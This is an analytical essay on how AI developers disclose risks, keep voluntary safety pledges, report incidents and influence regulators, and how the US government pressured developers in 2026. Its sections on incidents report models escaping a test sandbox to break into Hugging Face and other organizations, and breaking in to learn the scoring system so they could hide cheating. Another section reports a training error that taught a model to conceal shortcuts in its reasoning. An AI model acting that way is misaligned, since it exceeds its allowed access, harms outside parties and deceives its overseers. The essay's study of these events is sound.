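Seven companies signed the White House pledges in July 2023. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Only the public reporting pledge commits a company to publish its evidence. These reports should cover a model's capabilities, its limitations, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the safety tests the company ran.

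The pledges' wording leaves some doubt about which models they cover. The July signatories' promises apply to models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, the pledges cover nearly every major model since, but if it moves, a company owes a report only when it takes the overall lead. The September signatories accepted a clearer test, which covers any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. The pledges also call for some outside oversight, but PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) notes that they don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

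Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and nine of them had already signed the White House pledges. The UK government announced that the companies would be publicly transparent about their approach to frontier safety. Leading developers that had no safety framework were to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, broke its promise to publish a framework. It still had not published one in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index also recommends that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full framework.

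### What researchers found when they checked

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 White House signatories. They broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models internally or limits access to model weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the pledges.

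The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its detailed table. The figures differ because the first uses a score of zero for Palantir and the second uses full marks. The 23% figure is probably better, because the study's overall average (53.3% before rounding) can be reproduced only if Palantir has full marks.

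Neither number is good evidence of how well companies guard their weights, because companies had not promised to publish their security details, and doing so can help a thief. Suppose 80% of companies protected their weights properly and 40% of those published proof. Then 68% of all companies would score zero, which is close to the actual share, and about 70% of those companies would have kept their pledge. The scores would be the same if only 32% of companies protected their weights and all of those published proof.

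A missing document is stronger evidence that a company broke a pledge if the company had a reason to publish it. A bounty for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so the average of 34% on that pledge is harder to excuse. Companies averaged 64% on public reporting, a pledge they can keep only by publishing. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations that met the study's standard. Some of the other 11 build few models of their own and may never have released one that the pledges cover.

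The scoring was also generous in places. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-made audio and images, partly because those that make neither got full marks. The eight that make either one averaged 84%. Companies earned points for conduct that matched the pledges even if they would have done the same without signing, so the study doesn't show whether the pledges caused that conduct.

### Scores repeated over time

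The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives better evidence than a single study could of whether companies became less open as their revenue grew, because researchers at Stanford and other universities have published it three times. It scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about subjects such as training data, computing, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

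Much of that fall may be due to a harder test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and added 55 new ones. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its language model generates text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. The index also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Scores fell for most of the companies assessed in 2024 as well, but those companies also faced the harder questions.

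The drop in participation is better evidence of a real retreat. Fourteen companies submitted reports to the researchers in 2024, but only seven did in 2025, although the researchers had contacted more companies. Anthropic was among those that stopped. One company that declined said its team was too busy. AI21 Labs took part but did not disclose the energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed a year earlier.

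The AI Safety Index covers safety practices more broadly, and its method has changed less. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition in winter 2025. A changed grade is therefore more likely to reflect a change in the company's practices. But the experts choose their own weights, and a small difference in score can change a grade. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, which was 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

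| Company | White House pledges (evidence to end of 2024) | Transparency Index, change from 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, winter 2025 to summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | C+ to C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | C+ to C |
| Google | 77% | −6 | C to C |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D to D+ |
| xAI | did not sign | first scored in 2025 | D to F |

These scores have no simple relationship to revenue. Anthropic lost fewer points than OpenAI on transparency and kept its safety grade, even though its income grew much faster over this period.

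### Late and missing system cards

A yearly score can hide a lapse at a particular launch. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late and excused the delay by calling the first release experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 that July but did not publish its model card until August.

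OpenAI's explanation is stronger than Google's. GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, so a strict reading of the White House pledges might not require a report on it. Even the strictest reading would cover Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google itself described it. Still, both explanations depend on labels the companies chose themselves. A developer under pressure to launch could use such labels more often without openly ending its practice of publishing model cards.

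When a company publishes evaluation results, outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually reported evaluations but gave limited detail about their methods. No developer adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

Companies publish system cards for the models they release, so a model kept for internal use may not have one. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models. But one of the worst known accidents of 2026 involved an OpenAI prototype that the company never intended to release.

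### Admitting accidents

In July 2026 several OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. An internal alert followed on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence against its own models on 20 July and publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

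OpenAI spoke up quickly once it knew about the attack, but it learned of it a week late. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The full report in August gave dates showing that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. Silence would also have been risky, since Hugging Face was already investigating and might have traced the attack. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities but did not say when.

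OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine what had happened, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. The reviewers found that the models could already produce answers, and broke in mainly to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could hide their cheating. This is more worrying, and OpenAI deserves credit for leaving the reviewers free to publish it. But OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May. Its own report also omitted the exact instructions it had given the models, which makes it hard to judge whether those instructions encouraged the behavior.

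OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to real organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July, notified the organizations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The two organizations it had reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic could therefore have kept quiet more easily than OpenAI, so its report is better evidence of willingness to disclose.

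The search was incomplete, however. In August, while preparing files for a METR review, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts it had missed. They contained a fourth case, from January, which it disclosed in September, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports. Arranging an outside review therefore exposed a gap before the reviewers reached any conclusions. In July, without waiting for those conclusions, Anthropic had judged that its incidents were mainly operational failures and listed how they differed from OpenAI's.

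California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. A state official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Meta also disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Companies came forward after a rival had, which looks more like the assurance game than a race to say as little as possible. But a developer may look safer than its rivals only because it never searches its records and so has nothing to disclose.

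### Errors and discoveries that outsiders could not check

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training error that made a model better at hiding its shortcuts. Developers read a model's written reasoning partly to catch it misbehaving. During one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to that reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

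The error harmed no outsiders, and they probably would not have found out about it, so Google could have kept it to itself. Publishing it helps other developers avoid the same mistake. Google gave up little by doing so, though, because it used the episode to support its existing policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Outsiders would need the training records to verify the figures.

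On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

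Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer-verified proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the right one.

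The December findings concern algorithms now in use, so publishing the methods could have helped attackers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the US government, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). That confirmation is an outside check, but the public still has to trust the companies and governments about how serious the danger is. Concern for public safety explains the secrecy better than a wish to hide bad news does, since the announcement also advertised how capable the companies' models are.

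| Disclosure | Who outside the company knew first | Time before the company told the public | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected it | 8 days after the attack's peak | METR and Redwood Research, for one week of activity |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Its testing partner and the organizations it could reach | About three months after the earliest, 6 days after finding all three | METR review |
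| Anthropic's fourth incident | Not public | About eight months | Part of the same METR review |
| Google's training error | Not public | Not public | None public |
| Cryptographic weaknesses | US government | Not public | British cybersecurity agency |

Outside these emergencies, METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and published its assessment. Its assessment gives readers an independent opinion without exposing the sensitive material, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite and what they may see.

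### What a stock-market listing adds

By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes. Anthropic's listing that November added legal duties. A company selling shares to the public in the United States must disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important, and investors can sue if its registration statement is false or omits required information. Anthropic's prospectus therefore included financial details it had never had to publish before, along with warnings such as the one about measuring alignment.

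Such warnings describe what could go wrong and partly serve to protect the company from lawsuits, but they are not test results. A listed company must publish regular financial reports and promptly disclose certain events, but it has no general duty to reveal everything investors might want to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under one of the main antifraud provisions and must show that the omission made another statement misleading.

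The standard also protects investors, not the people a model might harm. A $50 million accident would have cost Anthropic 3.6% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but only 0.3% a year later. A small accident can still matter to investors if it threatens the company's reputation or invites a ban. But as a company's revenue rises, it can more easily leave an accident out of a filing, even when the harm to outsiders is the same.

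A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires a listed company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is important to investors. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information. OpenAI's models had moved through OpenAI's research network before reaching Hugging Face, so a listed company in its position might have had to consider reporting the incident. Anthropic's models mostly endangered other people's systems, which the rule does not clearly cover.

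A stock market listing does not require a company to publish system cards. Google's parent, Alphabet, has been publicly traded since 2004, and Google still released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

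## How companies can come to shape their overseers

Companies that choose what to disclose also help decide what an overseer may demand, by lobbying legislators, funding candidates, hiring former officials and drafting bills. Some of this gives governments knowledge they lack, but some may lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Scholars of capture disagree about whether companies get more of what they want as they grow richer.

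### Explanations of capture

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation it is under, which then works mainly for its benefit. Voters have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars, while the companies that gain from it have strong reason to campaign for it. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year or more, and thought an informed public would have voted them down. Refiners preferred quotas to cash because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep new rivals out.

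Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers a total of $1 billion a year and be worth a total of $2 billion to 250 million adults. Each developer has $200 million at stake and each adult has $8. If both totals grow tenfold, each developer has $2 billion at stake, but each adult has only $80, which barely justifies the time it takes to read the bill. Stigler thought that larger industries face more opposition, but that the cost of winning legislation probably rises more slowly than an industry's size. If he is right, higher profits should bring companies more influence.

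Organized opponents can weaken an industry's influence over its regulator. Stigler found that states were less likely to license an occupation when its members worked mostly for businesses, which had reason to resist. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many well-organized groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. These groups could also sway a regulator, though not necessarily toward the public interest.

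Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) adds a politician who needs support from both the industry and the voters. Each side gives more support as it receives more money, but each extra dollar adds less support than the last. Suppose the politician values the two sides equally and splits $100 million evenly between them. If the total doubles and the industry keeps the whole increase, the industry has $150 million and the public has $50 million. The politician would then gain support by moving back toward an even split. Peltzman therefore expected regulation to favor producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms, which is close to the opposite of what Stigler's account implies for a fast-growing industry.

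Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, modeled an agency that may discover something a company wants to hide from the legislature. The company can reward the agency for keeping quiet. Suppose a finding would delay a launch by 30 days, and a favor is worth a tenth as much to an official as it costs the company. On the earlier figures, the delay would cost a company with $1 billion of revenue about $8 million, so it could offer a favor worth up to $800,000 to the official. At $50 billion of revenue, the favor could be worth $41 million. It could be a well-paid job a year later rather than a bribe.

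In Laffont and Tirole's model, the danger that companies will sway their regulator grows with profits, but it depends on how much they gain from the legislature knowing less. Regulation therefore doesn't simply go to whoever would pay the most. One remedy is to reduce what companies have at stake in the agency's decisions.

These theories explain why capture might happen, but proving that it has happened is harder. Carpenter and Moss, editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), require evidence that regulation has repeatedly moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. The definition in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) also requires that the industry intended the change and acted to cause it. Rising profits strengthen the motive for capture, but motive alone does not meet this definition.

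The standard is demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that the editors, Moss and Carpenter, doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They separate weak capture, which makes a rule less useful to the public, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule. If having no rule is worth 0 to the public, lobbying that reduces a rule's value from 10 to 6 is weak capture, while lobbying that reduces it to −2 is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation is weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common.

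### Testers who need to be invited back

Most of this theory concerns agencies with legal powers. AISI and CAISI need a company's agreement just to see an unreleased model, so they have a reason to go easy on the company even if nobody offers them anything.

Suppose a mild tester keeps its access with probability 0.95 and learns 40 units of useful information per test. A strict tester asks harder questions and publishes more, so it keeps its access with probability 0.8 but learns 55 units per test.

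| Illustrative case | Mild tester | Strict tester |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, one launch | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 0.8 × 55 = 44 |
| High stakes, one launch | 0.95 × 40 = 38 | 0.6 × 55 = 33 |
| Legal right of access | 40 | 55 |

A tester does better by being strict while stakes are low. If higher stakes make the company less tolerant, and a strict tester's chance of access falls below about 69%, the tester does better by being mild. An official who cares only about public safety would make the same choice as one hoping for a job in the industry. A legal right of access removes this reason to be mild, because the tester gets the model either way.

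The single-launch figures understate the pressure on testers to be mild if a company that shuts a tester out never lets it back in. Over five launches at low stakes, the mild tester would then expect to learn about 172 units and the strict one about 148, so the mild tester would learn more even before the stakes rose. The example also treats all information as equally important, but the 15 units that the mild tester never learns may include the finding that would have stopped a launch.

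No public evidence shows that AISI or CAISI has softened a test to protect its access. Such softening would be hard to detect, because it would consist mainly of testers leaving questions out. The 2024 report on how easily American testers got around Claude's safeguards is evidence against it. However, METR let OpenAI approve what it published about GPT-5. Given the White House's request, AISI probably didn't lose access to Mythos 5.1 as punishment for being strict.

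If testers did grow milder for this reason, the change might not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the company may not have intended it, but the public would lose the same information either way.

### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of industry influence on American AI policy. The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees were worried about the industry's influence but did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

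The interviewees were more concerned about companies influencing what policymakers hear than about donations and gifts. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and companies withholding or selecting information in 9. Donations and gifts came up in only 4. One interviewee said companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them than the government does.

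Some interviewees thought voluntary oversight could set the agenda for regulation. Anthropic's RSP and the White House pledges gave legislators a ready-made picture of what rules might look like. This can help the public if the practices are good, and Wei and colleagues note that self-regulation is often beneficial. But a legislature that copies a company's framework also copies the company's decisions about what to leave out. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may like such laws because they cost the companies little extra and force rivals to meet the same standard.

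Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One said developers were not yet seeking protection from rivals because they had not managed to commercialize their products. That was a reasonable view in early 2024, but developers' revenue has since grown enormously, so the study is a poor guide to what they want now. It also relies on a small sample of opinions about activity that mostly takes place in private.

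Later work gives reasons to expect more influence but doesn't measure it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI especially prone to capture, since lawmakers seek advice from the companies they might regulate. Von Knebel, in a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, adds that regulators struggle to recruit specialists who can earn more in the private sector. Higher AI revenue probably makes recruitment harder by raising the salaries governments must compete with.

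### Lobbying, elections and jobs

Developers' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, and Anthropic reported $280,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025, which was at most 0.03% of its annualized revenue at the end of that year. Over those two years, OpenAI's lobbying spending grew about as fast as its revenue, while Anthropic's grew about elevenfold as its revenue grew nearly a hundredfold. Alphabet and Meta each spend well over $10 million a year, though on many subjects besides AI.

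Even before this growth, industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. Companies with large lobbying budgets can still lose. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Several large technology companies had reportedly supported the ban, and Anthropic had opposed it.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. They argue that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Stigler described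 this tactic in 1971, warning that industries denied a favor would work to elect "a more complaisant successor."

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation, nearly seven times what the company spent on lobbying in all of 2025. Frontier developers and their executives have paid for both sides of the debate over AI regulation. This spending is evidence of influence, but it fits poorly with the idea of a single industry buying the policy it wants. To show capture, someone would have to trace a specific weakening of the law to the money and show that the weaker version served the public less well.

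Staff move in both directions between developers and testers. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at Britain's AISI, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute when it signed its first testing agreements, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October Rishi Sunak, who had founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. He said the pay would go to charity, and British rules barred him from lobbying ministers for two years after leaving office.

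De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why officials' moves into industry jobs are difficult to police. A bribe requires an agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. The prospect of a job can influence officials without one, because they can see whom the industry hires and act accordingly. A company that hires an official as a reward for leniency can also say that it hired them for their skill, which will often be true.

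When companies hire for skill, officials have a reason to do their jobs well, because finding serious flaws shows their ability. Kelly's institute published its unflattering findings about Claude a few months before she joined Anthropic, which would be surprising if she had traded leniency for a job. Testing bodies also have few places to recruit outside the companies, and someone who has never worked on a frontier model will probably take longer to find flaws in one. The known moves between companies and testing bodies show that both draw on the same small pool of people, but nobody has linked any of these moves to a more lenient test.

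### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft is unusually direct evidence of what a frontier developer asks for in private. A company spokesperson said it reflected proposals Anthropic had advocated openly since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

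Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The government could then ask a court to block a model that threatened to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports.

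Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker and said it might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. But Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

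Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the company's fullest early reply. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces it and disputes it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

| Provision of the draft | Criticism | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators certify themselves, and developers may pay them | Evaluators will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit (Charlie Bullock of LawAI) | No direct answer in Cimino's four points, but states should keep a role in setting evaluators' standards |
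| A court decides whether to block a model, without deferring to the government or evaluators | The court must weigh harm to the developer but need not weigh the harm of leaving the model available (Nathan Calvin of Encode) | The power to halt a model is open to abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Too high, especially after the accidents of 2026 (Mowshowitz) | The figures come from California law and probably need another look |
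| Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI | The Commerce Department cannot set standards either, so only Congress could strengthen the rules (Hashim) | The wording was "not precise enough" and will change |

The draft's rules on evaluators would recreate the problem of lenient evaluators in a privately run system. They forbid payment that depends on an evaluation's results, but a developer could still choose a different evaluator next time. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark warned that private regulators who sell their services to AI companies might help those companies cheat on the government's goals. Under their proposal, the government would oversee the private regulators closely, at considerable public expense. *Both eyes open* (2023) adds that if being first to market is very profitable, what companies can offer evaluators may outweigh any incentive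 from the government.

Hashim and Mowshowitz both read the draft as Anthropic protecting itself. The US government had used export controls against the company that summer, so it had reason to fear federal officials who could block its models without convincing a judge. That concern is legitimate and does not imply bad faith. But the court test would protect every developer, including careless ones, and the clause on state laws did nothing to restrain those federal officials.

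Amodei made further concessions on 7 December in a post on X, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) translated in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic should not have presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and that the clause overriding state laws was too broad. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He said it would support mandatory testing and audits, giving evaluators the kind of access employees have, and delaying or blocking dangerous models. Federal rules would serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

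The episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the draft had not changed any law. Once the text became public, critics changed Anthropic's position more than private discussions apparently had. Anthropic's influence is also limited when it asks for more regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company for Amodei's latest proposals. Still, a draft can matter without becoming law if legislators use it as the starting point for a compromise.

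### Expertise, conviction and smaller rivals

Governments need companies' help to write workable rules, so frequent contact with industry is weak evidence of regulatory capture. A company sharing expertise should sometimes supply facts that hurt its own case. The Anthropic draft partly meets this standard, because its sections on containment and automated research cover problems the company has had to admit in its own work.

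It is hard to tell sincere support for regulation from support that is good for business. Wei and colleagues report that many companies favor regulation in public but are much less supportive in private. The leaked draft partly fits that pattern, because it was weaker than Amodei's public essays. Cimino explained that some of the ideas in those essays were too new to turn into legislation. Amodei says Anthropic generally seeks the strictest rules that are politically achievable, an approach he says has drawn criticism from both opponents of regulation and safety advocates. His claim will be easier to judge if the company has to choose between a strong bill that might pass and a weaker one that suits it better.

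Incumbents may also want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that established AI companies could use safety concerns to push for such rules. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on compliance, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in annual revenue and 0.1% for one with $50 billion. It would have been 2.5% of OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2023, so this strategy has become more attractive as the leading companies have grown. It can work even when the rules benefit the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug testing, which protects patients but costs more than small innovators can easily afford.

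However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought the idea made little sense for AI, where the cost of a training run, which can reach a billion dollars, already keeps most rivals out.

Anthropic's draft would also do little to keep out competitors. A company trying to burden its rivals would ask for expensive licensed audits and detailed standards, and the draft included neither. Amodei's later proposals would burden developers more, but not all of them favor incumbents. A fixed audit fee is hardest on small developers, while a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research is hardest on the leading developer.

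## Government pressure that makes voluntary testing hard to refuse

No U.S. federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing an AI model. Yet in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market and decided when OpenAI could sell its newest one to the public. It used powers Congress had granted for other purposes, along with requests the companies could legally have refused.

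### How a state gets cooperation without a licensing law

Export controls are the strongest of these powers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely basis for the order against Anthropic. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. US rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, so a control on an AI model can affect domestic customers and the developer's staff.

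The government can apply weaker pressure through procurement. It can stop buying from a company or label it a security risk, and that label may also drive away private customers that do business with the government.

Informal requests are the easiest to make because officials don't have to cite a law or show any evidence. A company asked to postpone a launch has to guess whether an order will follow if it refuses. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day. A two-week delay would cost the company $140 million, and a 90-day ban would cost it $900 million. If refusing the delay could bring the ban, the company does better to agree when it thinks the chance of a ban is above about 16%.

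That threshold would be the same for a model that earned ten times as much, because a ban would also cost the company ten times as much.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration first put pressure on Anthropic through procurement. After the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense designated it a supply-chain risk in February 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports the Pentagon's view that a private company's rules should not constrain military policy. The dispute went to federal court.

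Other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused. The day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Adam Conner, who wrote it, believes OpenAI noticed how the government had treated Anthropic.

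The designation did not visibly slow Anthropic's growth. Its annualized revenue more than quadrupled between the end of 2025 and May 2026. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company still relies heavily on federal contracts, but growth this fast suggests private customers matter far more. As a developer's private sales grow, procurement probably gives a government less influence over it.

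### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models count as "covered frontier models." It gave them the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework through which developers could lend those models to the government for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

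Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than the 30 days that news reports often describe. If a 13-day preview for partners followed a 30-day review, and the company could not sell the model more widely during either, the wait would be 43 days. On the earlier rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that would cost OpenAI about $700 million.

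The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This protects developers less than it appears to, because the disclaimer covers only that section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

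The White House presented the arrangement as limited. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it said in a statement quoted by PBS, adding that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how models would be chosen.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable was the safeguarded model for general use and Mythos was the restricted one, as with the later 5.1 versions. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

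At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit, says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended two of its models for everyone.

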